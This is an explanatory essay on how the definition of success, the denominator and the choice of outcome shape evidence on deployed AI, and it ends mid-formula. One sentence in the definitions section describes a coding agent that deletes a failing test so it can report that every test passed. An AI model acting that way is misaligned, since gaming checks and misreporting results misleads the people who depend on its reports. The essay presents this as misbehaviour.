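# How the definition of success shapes the evidence on whether deployed AI systems work

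## Why findings conflict, and the evaluation terms needed to compare them

Companies, hospitals and government departments now use AI systems for a good deal of everyday work, and researchers are increasingly studying whether those systems do what their buyers wanted. This research covers deployments, meaning AI systems used for real work rather than in demonstrations or benchmark tests. A deployment may be a pilot, a limited trial before a decision to adopt, or it may be in production, meaning the system is a regular part of an organisation's work.

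The headline results appear to contradict each other. MIT's NANDA project reported in 2025 that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed managers who run corporate IT infrastructure and found that 28% of AI uses fully succeeded and 20% failed. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) described 51 deployments, all of them successful.

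These three findings can all be true because they address different questions. The NANDA figure is a share of organisations, Gartner's is a share of individual uses judged against the return that managers had expected, and the playbook contains no failures because its authors looked for successes. A success rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator (the total of which it is a share) and its outcome measure (the observable result used to decide whether a system worked).

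### From inputs to wider effects

Program evaluation is the set of methods for finding out whether an intervention achieves its aims, and why. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on the subject, defines an intervention as anything meant to bring about change, which includes AI systems as well as regulations. Process evaluation examines how people delivered the intervention, impact evaluation what difference it made, and value-for-money evaluation whether the benefits justified the cost. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* states that the same principles apply to AI. It does not count benchmark testing as impact evaluation. A benchmark can show that a system is capable, but not what happens when a busy office uses it.

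Evaluators usually begin by writing down how the intervention is supposed to work, as a chain from inputs and activities (money, staff time, installation) to outputs (what the system produces), outcomes (the early or medium-term results) and wider effects, often called impacts. In one of the UK government's hypothetical examples, patients with a chronic lung disease wear a monitoring device, and an AI system uses the data to warn their doctor when a flare-up looks likely. Handing out the devices is an activity. The warnings and the preventive treatments that follow are outputs. Fewer flare-ups and hospital admissions are outcomes, and better health and lower costs for the health service are impacts. Impacts can also be unwelcome, for example if patients and staff come to rely on the warnings and neglect the medication.

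Researchers can define success as a result at any point along this chain. *CIRCLE* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI in real settings, criticizes most AI evaluation for stopping at the immediate outputs of a model tested in isolation. One study could correctly report that the lung monitor issued thousands of accurate warnings, while another correctly reported that hospital admissions did not fall.

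Every link in the chain is an assumption, and designers usually miss some of them. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss analysed a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people and found more than a dozen. Young people must hear about the training, sign up, attend, learn, look for work in a place that has jobs, and find employers willing to hire them. Weiss wanted evaluations to show which assumptions break down, and where. She also thought the length of the chain helped to explain why such programmes have such small benefits, with employment 5 to 10 percent higher among participants in the best cases. As an invented example, if a chain has ten links and each holds for 90 percent of people, independently of the others, only about 35 percent reach the end.

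### Theory failure and implementation failure

An AI system may make no measurable difference because it does the job badly or because hardly anyone used it. In *The Essence of Program Theory*, Funnell and Rogers (2011) use the term *theory failure* for a programme that was carried out properly but still did not work, and *implementation failure* for one that was not carried out properly.

Their example is a programme that gives each participant seven apples a week to improve health. If health does not improve, an evaluator who looked only at the start and the end cannot tell whether apples are useless or whether these apples arrived unripe or were not eaten. An evaluator who also recorded deliveries, eating and vitamin C levels can find the step that failed. The table applies the same scheme to an AI assistant for office staff.

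| Staff have access | Staff use it | The task gets faster or better | The organisation's results improve | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Implementation failure |
| Yes | No | No | No | Adoption failure |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Theory failure: the assistant does not help with the task |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Theory failure: gains on the task do not reach the results |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Something else improved the results |
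| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent with the theory |

If staff had no access to the assistant, or had access but never used it, the study provides almost no evidence about how well the assistant does the work. The organisation has still wasted its money, so it is fair to say that the project failed, but not yet that the technology did. A buyer cannot use a count of failed projects that mixes these rows together to decide whether to pick a different product or train the staff.

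Low use is ambiguous, however. Staff may ignore an assistant because nobody showed them how it works, or they may have tried it for a week and found its drafts full of errors, in which case the low use is a symptom of theory failure. Usage logs alone can't distinguish between these explanations. HM Treasury says process evaluation should establish whether a disappointing result comes from an intervention's design or its delivery. In practice, that means talking to the people who stopped using the assistant.

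### The counterfactual and selection bias

An improvement that follows the introduction of an AI system may have another cause. The proper comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same work without the system. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because nobody can do the same work at the same moment both with and without the system, so every study uses a substitute.

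Conditions before deployment are often a poor substitute for what would have happened without the system. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) gives the example of an outcome that was already improving. If the average after deployment is better than before but worse than it would have been under the old trend, the system has done harm, even though a simple before-and-after comparison shows a gain.

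Comparing people who use the system with people who do not brings a different difficulty, because the two groups may never have been alike. A simple identity shows what such a comparison contains:

observed difference between users and non-users = effect on users + selection bias

In symbols, write Y₁ for a person's result with the system, Y₀ for the same person's result without it, and E for an average over a group. Then:

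E[Y₁ | users] − E[Y₀ | non-users] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | users] + (E[Y₀ | users] − E[Y₀ | non-users])

Subtracting the users' average result without the system from the left-hand side and then adding it back gives the right-hand side, so the two sides are equal for any data. The last term is the selection bias, the gap there would have been between the two groups if the system had never existed.

Selection bias can account for most of an apparent benefit. Suppose that claims handlers at an insurance company who use an AI assistant close 26 claims a day on average, and handlers who do not use it close 20, a difference of 6. But the quickest handlers were the ones who took up the assistant, and they would have closed 24 without it. The effect on users is therefore 26 − 24 = 2 claims a day, and the selection bias is 24 − 20 = 4, or two thirds of the difference.

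The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose the managers had given the assistant to struggling teams instead, and its users now close 19 claims a day while everyone else closes 20. The assistant seems to slow people down. But if its users would have closed only 16 without it, the effect is 3 extra claims a day and the selection bias is −4. The UK government's lung-disease example has a similar risk because doctors' practices volunteered for the pilot. Practices with sicker patients may have been keener to volunteer, which would make the device look worse than it is.

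The calculation depends on a number (24 in one case, 16 in the other) that the company's records do not contain. Random assignment avoids this problem. If chance decides who receives access, the two groups would on average have done equally well without the system, so the selection term is zero on average.

People who are randomly assigned access to a system may not use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the effect of offering the system, averaged over everyone who received the offer, and the effect among people who used it. If 100 handlers receive the assistant, 40 use it, and each of those 40 closes 2 more claims a day (these figures are also invented), then the effect of the offer is 0.8 more claims a day per handler, provided that the offer changes nothing for the other 60. A finance director deciding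 whether to buy 100 licences needs the 0.8 figure, while the 2 is more useful to a handler deciding whether to use the assistant.

### Stating the question as an estimand

The figures 0.8 and 2 measure different things, so neither is the "real" effect of the assistant. The exact quantity a study tries to estimate is called its estimand, and defining it means specifying for whom the effect is estimated, compared with what, on which outcome and over what period.

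The most careful account of the idea comes from medicine. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common technical requirements for testing drugs. It adopted the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), because it feared that people would misunderstand reported treatment effects. ICH wants researchers to fix the estimand first, then design the trial and choose a method of analysis. Working in the opposite order lets the available data determine what the study is about. An ICH estimand specifies the treatment and its alternative, the population, the variable to measure in each patient, and a summary across patients, such as an average. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2025) adds the handling of events that interrupt treatment as a separate component.

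For a deployed AI system the parts need some translation.

The population may consist of people, tasks or whole organisations, and an average over it can hide differences between groups. According to the guidelines on randomised trials, an average effect near zero is compatible with large gains for some groups and large losses for others.

The treatment is a specific version of a system, plus any training and integration that came with it. The UK government asks evaluators to name the model and describe how people used it, because the effects of AI may change substantially as the technology does. Two studies of the same product a year apart may cover quite different models.

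Evaluations usually compare an AI system with business as usual. Evaluators need to describe what that involves rather than assume it, because staff without the official assistant may well be using a chatbot of their own.

An outcome should be reported with the period over which it was measured, because a result can fade. Weiss cites a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego. After two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of the control group had jobs, and policy circles hailed it as a great success. A five-year follow-up indicated that some of the difference had gone.

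ICH uses the term "intercurrent events" for things that happen after treatment begins and either change what later measurements mean or prevent those measurements from existing. For example, patients may stop taking the drug, add another one, or die. In an office, staff may abandon the assistant or switch to a rival product, the supplier may upgrade the model halfway through the study, or management may shut the project down. ICH treats such events as part of the research question because they also happen in ordinary practice, and it lists five strategies for handling them. The table applies each strategy to a claims handler who stops using the assistant two months into a six-month study.

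| Strategy | What the study does with this handler | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Counts the results of all six months | What does giving people the assistant achieve? |
| Composite | Counts giving up as a failure in itself | How many people both stay with the assistant and do well? |
| While on treatment | Counts the first two months only | How well do people do for as long as they use it? |
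| Hypothetical | Estimates the results had the handler carried on | What would happen if nobody gave up? |
| Principal stratum | Leaves the handler out | What is the effect on people who would carry on using it? |

The choice can turn a failure into a success even when the measurements stay the same. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) describes the composite and principal stratum strategies as ways of eliminating the event, the first by redefining the outcome and the second by restricting the population. Principal strata are easy to get wrong. The group consists of everyone who *would* keep using the assistant if they had it, including people in the comparison group who never saw it. ICH warns against substituting the people who happened to stay. Comparing them with everyone else reintroduces selection bias.

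ICH also sees little use in some hypotheticals, such as how patients who stopped because of side effects would have fared had they continued, since being unable to tolerate a drug may itself be evidence of a bad result. Similarly, if staff abandoned an assistant because of its mistakes, estimating how well it would have performed had they tolerated those mistakes would make it look better than it was. A hypothetical about a model upgrade is easier to defend. A buyer might sensibly ask how version 3 would have performed if the supplier had not replaced it in the fourth month, although the answer is less useful once version 3 is no longer for sale. A study can use different strategies for different events, as long as it declares them.

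With these parts in hand, a vague claim such as "our assistant works" can become something that another person could check. One version, with invented details, runs as follows:

> Giving all 400 claims handlers at the company's two offices access to version 3 of the assistant and half a day's training raises the average number of claims closed per working day and not reopened within 30 days, compared with leaving them with the existing letter templates. The average covers the six months after access begins and includes handlers who stop using the assistant. It is not adjusted if the supplier upgrades the model.

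Each phrase in this estimand rules out one kind of false success. Without "not reopened", the assistant could count as successful by closing claims badly, and without "every handler counts", it could do so by driving away the handlers it did not suit. Because of the last clause, the study will measure the supplier's service over six months, including upgrades, and will not isolate version 3. A buyer who cares about version 3 itself needs a different estimand and probably a different study.

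### Bias, validity, reliability and misbehaviour

In the identity, selection bias was a gap between two groups of claims handlers. More generally, it is error caused by systematic differences between the cases studied and the cases the conclusion is about.

Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises when researchers can observe only the cases that lasted or succeeded. For example, a supplier's page of customer stories leaves out customers who cancelled.

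A study has internal validity to the extent that the system caused the difference the study found among its own cases. It has external validity to the extent that the finding holds elsewhere, such as in another organisation, in a larger roll-out or with a later model.

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results over repeated use and over time. If an assistant handles a claim correctly on Monday and gets an identical one wrong on Thursday, a test on Monday alone will miss the problem.

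Misbehaviour is an action by a model that violates its instructions, its stated limits or its users' reasonable expectations, whether or not the task gets done. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to report that all tests passed has misbehaved, even if the program works.

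## Choosing the outcome that counts as success

Evaluators of an AI system can count how many staff use it, how much it produces or how many tasks it finishes. They can also ask an expert whether the work is good enough, track what happens to the people the work is for, or calculate the financial effect. Which measure they choose can determine whether they find that the system works, even before they collect any data.

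### Six measures, from use to money

The table lists the measures roughly in order from activities to wider effects, using an AI assistant for a customer-support team as the example.

| Measure | Example | What it can show | What it misses | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of staff who open the assistant each week | Whether people have taken it up | Whether it helps them | Days |
| Output | Number of replies it drafts | Volume and speed | Whether the replies are right | Days |
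| Task completed | Number of inquiries closed | Whether jobs reach an end | Whether they end well | Days to weeks |
| Quality accepted by an expert | Share of replies a senior colleague would send | Whether the work meets a professional standard | Whether the customer's problem went away | Weeks |
| Benefit to the person served | Share of customers whose problem stays solved | Whether the work achieved its purpose | What it cost | Weeks to years |
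| Money | Support cost per solved problem | Whether the system is worth its price | Costs that fall on customers or staff | Months to years |

The early measures are cheap to collect, and evaluators can usually trace a change in them to the system. The later ones are closer to what the organisation wanted, but many other things affect them. A company's profit, for example, also depends on prices, competitors and interest rates, which can hide a real saving in one department.

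In their playbook, Pereira and colleagues describe an AI deployment in a six-person team that handles security alerts. Once the AI system was sorting the alerts, the team handled 40,000 a month instead of 1,500, and the work took the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff instead of six. A security team's purpose is to catch attacks, but the playbook doesn't report how many real attacks the team caught or missed. The team probably catches more than it did, since it used to give low-priority alerts little attention, but measures of output and staffing don't show whether it does.

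A system can also save money while making errors. A logistics company in the same collection used AI to process repair invoices, cut the staff on that job from seven to two and put the value at more than $1 million. The system handled 85% of invoices correctly, and the company's president was happy with 80% because he wanted immediate savings and an end to the backlog. If the two remaining employees fix the errors, the staffing figure already includes the cost, but if the repair shops fix them, the cost doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

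A system can produce good output without improving the work of the people who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI in medical diagnosis, including a randomised trial in which doctors reasoned through written cases. GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 92% on its own. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

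### Deflected customers and helped customers

A communications company in the playbook reported that its AI support system deflected 82% of tickets and had a resolution rate of 71%. A ticket is the record of one inquiry, and a deflected ticket is one that never reaches a human agent.

Deflection is weak evidence of help because customers may not reach a human agent for many reasons. The AI may have solved the problem, or the customer may have given up, found the answer in a forum, left for a competitor or believed a wrong answer. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for incorrect fare advice from its chatbot. If no employee took part in that conversation, a deflection count would have included it among the successes.

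The playbook's glossary is inconsistent about whether a deflected inquiry has been resolved. It defines the deflection rate as the share of inquiries that AI resolves without a human agent, but it defines the self-service resolution rate as the share of deflected interactions that are "actually resolved, not just deflected". Under the first definition, every deflected inquiry is already resolved, so the second rate would always be 100%.

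The case itself doesn't state what the 71% is a share of. For every 1,000 inquiries, 820 were deflected, and the rest of the picture depends on the denominator:

| What the 71% is a share of | Solved by the AI | Deflected but not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Deflected inquiries | 582 | 238 |
| All inquiries, counting only those the AI solved | 710 | 110 |
| All inquiries, counting those that the AI or the staff solved | 530 to 710 | 110 to 290 |

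The last row is a range because the staff handled 180 inquiries and may have solved anywhere from none to all of them. So between 11% and 29% of inquiries ended with neither a solution nor a human agent. The first row fits the glossary better, which would put this share at about 24%.

The two rates are also comparable only if they cover the same inquiries. A company might calculate deflection over everything that arrives and resolution only over the questions it sends to the chatbot. The rates also depend on whether the company counts customers or tickets. Suppose 100 customers write in and the AI solves 60 of their problems at the first attempt. The other 40 customers each write three times and then give up. The company has 180 tickets and a deflection rate of 100%, but its resolution rate is 60% per customer and 33% per ticket.

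Companies also have to decide whether a customer's problem has been solved. They may rely on the customer's word, a few days of silence or the AI's own judgement. Companies that rely on silence count everyone who gave up as satisfied.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening offers firmer evidence, because researchers measured several outcomes in one large randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women. Half were assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. The table combines these results with earlier ones from the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

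| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading | Verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – | Large saving |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Clear increase |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No worse, but a reduction is unproven |
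| Deaths from breast cancer | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

The researchers had chosen the fourth row, interval cancers, as their primary outcome in advance, although a hospital short of radiologists might read only the first. Interval cancers are those found between screenings, and they include cancers that the readers missed. If the AI had saved work by overlooking tumours, some of them would have appeared in that row.

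The trial used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI narrowly passed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces these cancers, even though the observed rate was 12% lower.

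AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but finding harmless cancers also raises it. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. It is somewhat reassuring that Gommers and colleagues saw the improvement in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to where they began. But as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's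 analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

The more important outcomes also took longer to measure. An early analysis of about 80,000 women showed the saving in work, but the rise in detection was not quite statistically significant. The result on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, three years after the last woman had joined, because these cancers can take two years to be found.

### Sepsis alerts that arrive after the doctor

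Evaluators of a warning system also have to decide how late a correct warning can come and still count. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and some hospitals use AI to alert doctors to patients who may be developing it. Sánchez cites an outside test of one such model, already in use, which had an "area under the curve" of 0.63. This means that the model had a 63% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

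A model's apparent accuracy depends on which alerts the evaluators count as successes. Suppose that 100 patients develop sepsis and the system issues an alert for 60 of them during their hospital stay. For 40 of those 60, doctors had already ordered tests or started antibiotics before the alert. The system would have detected 60% of cases, but only 20% before doctors had acted.

Late alerts are also the easiest to get right. If the model's inputs include test orders and prescriptions, a high score may reflect only what the doctors already suspected. An evaluator who wants to know whether the alerts help should exclude every score issued after the doctors acted. A study of benefit to patients would also measure how soon they were treated and how many survived.

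### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

Most coding benchmarks use automated tests to decide whether an AI-written change works. In an open-source project, maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards. It asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, to review 296 AI-written solutions to the benchmark's problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

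Maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges either. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without it. The adjustment seems fair, but the baseline comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include the baseline's uncertainty.

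Some rejections were about style, but in other cases the change broke other code or failed to fix the problem, so the tests had missed real faults. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise, so METR does not conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes that programmers write a test to check one specific change, so the test may reject a different but equally valid solution. METR checked a small sample of 27 issues for this problem and found it in one.

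Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers set tasks from their own projects and wrote the marking criteria. A solution that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero, while other criteria, such as readability, only raise or lower the mark. Automated checks and a language model apply the criteria, rather than the maintainers themselves, so the marks approximate the maintainers' judgement.

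One task was to add a function through which a program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would have seen the same text, but the solution failed a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

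When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, the best score on its 100 hardest tasks was 34.3%. By autumn several models scored around 50%, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
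| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to last. A buyer who relied on the older version of the benchmark would have thought SWE-2 was nearly as good as the leaders. In November, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on the new version.

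Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses automated tests to grade command-line work, and 50.9% on FrontierCode 1.1. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their standards, so the definition of success may not explain the whole gap. METR's older comparison isolates the effect of the definition better, because it applied both standards to the same code.

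### What evaluators of AI agents usually measure

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues examined which outcomes researchers choose when they evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human help. They screened 138 papers and kept 84 that proposed or applied an evaluation method. Of these, 83% used technical measures such as accuracy or speed, 53% looked at safety or governance, 30% included human-centred measures such as trust and ease of use, and 30% included economic measures. Only 5% measured outcomes over time.

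The imbalance is probably real, but the exact percentages are less reliable. A paper qualified for a category if it met any one criterion there, so a single figure for response time counted as much as a thorough set of tests. Simulated human ratings, for instance from a language model, also counted as human-centred, which may make the 30% too high. The figures for technical measures conflict, too. These measures reportedly appeared in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but in only 83% of all papers. If those two groups make up the whole sample, the overall share has to lie between theirs. One chart uses all 138 screened papers as its base, so the percentages may have different denominators.

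The search ended in April 2025 and could not cover companies' private evaluations. The paper's title also claims more than its count of papers supports. If researchers rarely measure economic results, this literature doesn't support industry's claims about productivity, but those claims could still be true.

### When a measure becomes a target

In the 1970s the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. For example, a customer support manager with a target for deflection, the share of queries that never reach a human agent, can meet it by hiding the phone number.

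Staff use is an equally vulnerable measure of success. In the seven playbook cases where AI changed a whole organisation, Pereira and colleagues found that senior sponsors had made adoption a formal company goal and tied bonuses to it. This may have been good management, because it persuaded people to try the system, but it also made use an unreliable measure. Staff who open an assistant for a bonus look the same in the usage logs as staff who find it useful.

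A benchmark can lose its value without anyone intending to cheat. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning that test because of growing contamination, meaning that its problems had entered the data companies use to train their models, so a high score might reflect memorization as much as coding skill.

### How long to wait

The best-known argument for patience is the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson set out in 2021. A company that adopts a technology as general as AI also has to redesign its processes and retrain its staff. Pereira and colleagues cite an estimate that companies spend up to $10 on this work for every $1 they spend on technology. National statistics mostly don't count this spending as investment, so they understate productivity growth while companies are making the changes and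 overstate it later, when the benefits arrive. Within a single company, productivity can actually fall, because employees who are documenting processes are not doing their usual jobs.

The date of the evaluation can determine whether a project counts as a success. Suppose a hypothetical project costs $300,000 in its first year and $50,000 in each later year. It saves $100,000 in the first year, $250,000 in the second and $300,000 in the third. The company has lost $200,000 after one year, has broken even after two and is ahead by $250,000 after three. A second project has the same costs but saves only $100,000 every year. The two projects have the same net loss after one year, but after three years the second still has a net loss of $100,000.

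The J-curve is a good reason not to declare failure after a year, but it isn't evidence that returns will come. Pereira and colleagues write that their data capture the J-curve precisely. But they selected successful deployments, so their sample could not include a company that entered the dip and never recovered. Managers who appeal to the J-curve should say beforehand when they expect the upturn and what will improve first, because otherwise they can explain away any bad result by saying it is too early.

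Measuring outcomes later can also reveal harm. Sánchez describes a trial of AI in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI, against 40.4% without it. In a separate study, after AI had become routine, the detection rate in examinations done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That was only a before-and-after comparison, but a short trial of doctors working with AI could not have detected a loss of skill.

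### Choosing one primary measure and its guards

Evaluators should name one primary measure before they see any results. If they don't, whoever writes the report can choose the most flattering outcome, and there will often be one. Suppose they test a useless system on six independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false success. The probability that at least one measure shows a false success is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

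An evaluation can instead combine its results into a single score. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggest a weighted average of technical, human-centred, temporal and contextual results, with weights such as 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25. A system that scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.76 on these would get 0.55 overall, the same as a system that scores 0.55 on all four. The average hides the first system's serious problems with users and stability.

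It is safer to pair the primary measure with guards, meaning other measures that must stay within a fixed limit however good the main result looks. FrontierCode's blockers work in this way. An organisation could choose its measures as follows:

1. Write down the decision that the study should inform, and its date.
2. Start with the benefit to the person served. Move to an earlier measure only if the benefit will take too long to appear or the system is too small a part of the service to affect it. In that case, look for evidence that the earlier measure leads to the benefit, and keep tracking the benefit after the decision.
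3. Define the measure in full, including its denominator, its unit, its period and who judges each case.
4. Try to cheat. Lu and colleagues had the author of each coding task play a lazy or hostile programmer and look for a bad solution that would pass. A support team can do the same with its own targets, and each trick that works calls for a tighter definition or a guard.
5. Set a limit for each guard, and agree what will happen if the system crosses it.
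6. Fix the dates of the interim and final readings, and the result that would count as failure.

A hypothetical primary measure for the support team is the share of customers whose problem is solved within seven days and who don't have to ask about it again within 30. The denominator is everyone who contacts the team through any channel, including people who abandon the chat. The team could still cheat by giving refunds to anyone who complains, so one guard limits the rise in refunds per customer to 5%. It could also make human agents almost impossible to reach, so another guard limits the wait for an agent to ten minutes. Finally, it could mark problems as solved when they aren't, so an independent interviewer phones 200 randomly chosen customers.

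If the company mainly wants to save money, it can use cost per customer as the primary measure and solved problems as the guard. Before the pilot starts, the company sets the maximum acceptable fall in solved problems.

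## Working out what a failure rate is a percentage of

Even after an organisation has settled what counts as success, its failure rate can depend heavily on which cases it divides by. One example is the 95% failure figure from MIT's NANDA project. NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized AI) grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work with one another. It published *The GenAI Divide*, by Aditya Challapally, Chris Pease, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari, in July 2025. *The GenAI Divide* drew on interviews with people from 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of 300 public AI initiatives.

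The MIT report's summary gave the share of organisations getting "zero return" from generative AI as 95%. Most people saw a different version of the figure. The Fortune article that made it famous, Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), was headlined with the claim that 95% of generative AI *pilots* at companies were failing, and Forbes and Inc. ran similar headlines. The two versions need different denominators, because an organisation that never ran a pilot can't have had one fail.

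### From investigation to success

The closest thing to a source for the 95% is a chart of how far organisations got with task-specific AI tools, which do one job such as reviewing contracts, and with general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. The first three rows of the table come from the chart, and the last two are calculated by dividing those figures.

| | Task-specific tools | General-purpose tools |
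|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Piloted | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented | 5% | 40% |
| Successes per organisation that investigated | 8% | 50% |
| Successes per organisation that piloted | 25% | 80% |

Of every 100 organisations, 40 never looked into a task-specific tool, 40 looked but did not try one, 15 ran a pilot that had not led to success, and 5 succeeded. So 80 of the 95 supposed failures never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares counting these 80 as failures to counting Tinder users who have never been on a date as failed marriages.

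The 5% is a reasonable figure for an economist who wants to know how widely organisations were benefiting from these tools in early 2025. The 25% is more useful to a company about to start a pilot. The 8% is harder to use, because some organisations will have investigated a tool and sensibly decided they didn't need it.

The NANDA report describes the 5% as a share of organisations in one place and as a share of pilots in another. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, could not tell whether the figure referred to everyone who investigated AI or only to those who piloted a task-specific tool.

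The simplest reading of the chart is Wiblin's, in which every percentage is a share of all the organisations. The 5% can be a share of pilots only if the chart covers more than the 52 interviewed organisations. If it covers only those 52, about ten ran a pilot, and 5% of ten is half an organisation. Adding the survey responses would give 205 cases, 41 pilots and two successes, which is possible.

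### Several definitions of success

The NANDA report also contains at least three definitions of success:

- Users or executives have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.
- The organisation has deployed the tool beyond the pilot stage, with measurable performance indicators.
- The tool has had a measurable effect on profit and loss.

Suppose a company's legal department adopts an AI tool for reviewing contracts. Six months later everyone uses it, and the department's records show that a review takes a day less than before. The tool meets the second definition. It also meets the first if the head of the department tells an interviewer that the improvement is large and lasting. But if the department still has the same staff and budget, the company's accounts may show no change, in which case the tool fails the third.

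Under each of these definitions, a tool can count as unsuccessful and still bring some return. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, made this point in a post from the week the figure spread, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025). A tool's benefit can be real but too modest to be called marked. Wiblin adds that the effect had to appear within six months, so a project that was breaking even, or on course to make a profit the following year, would have counted as a failure. Any company in the early dip of the J-curve would also have counted as a failure.

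The headline also leaves out the general-purpose tools. According to the chart, 40% of organisations had successfully implemented one, and staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used such tools for work. The paper sets this aside on the grounds that chatbots mainly improve individual productivity, not profit. That may be right, but the paper's first definition counts a productivity gain as success.

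The report calls its figures "directionally accurate" and explains that they come from individual interviews, not official company reporting. It also warns that its sample might not represent every region or type of business, and that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties might differ from those that declined. Werbach objected that a claim that 95% of organisations get nothing is a specific number, not a direction. He also noticed that the interviewers had a question about return on investment, but the report contains no breakdown of the answers.

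### What 52 interviews can show

Wiblin infers that the 5% comes from the interviews alone, which would make it two or three organisations. That is plausible but uncertain. Two out of 52 is 3.8% and three is 5.8%, so no whole number of organisations gives exactly 5%. The 5% may be rounded, since every figure in the chart is a multiple of five.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved such a small count. For three successes in 52, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the underlying success rate p at which a random sample would contain three successes or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

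Σ C(52, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁵²⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing over i = 0, 1, 2, 3

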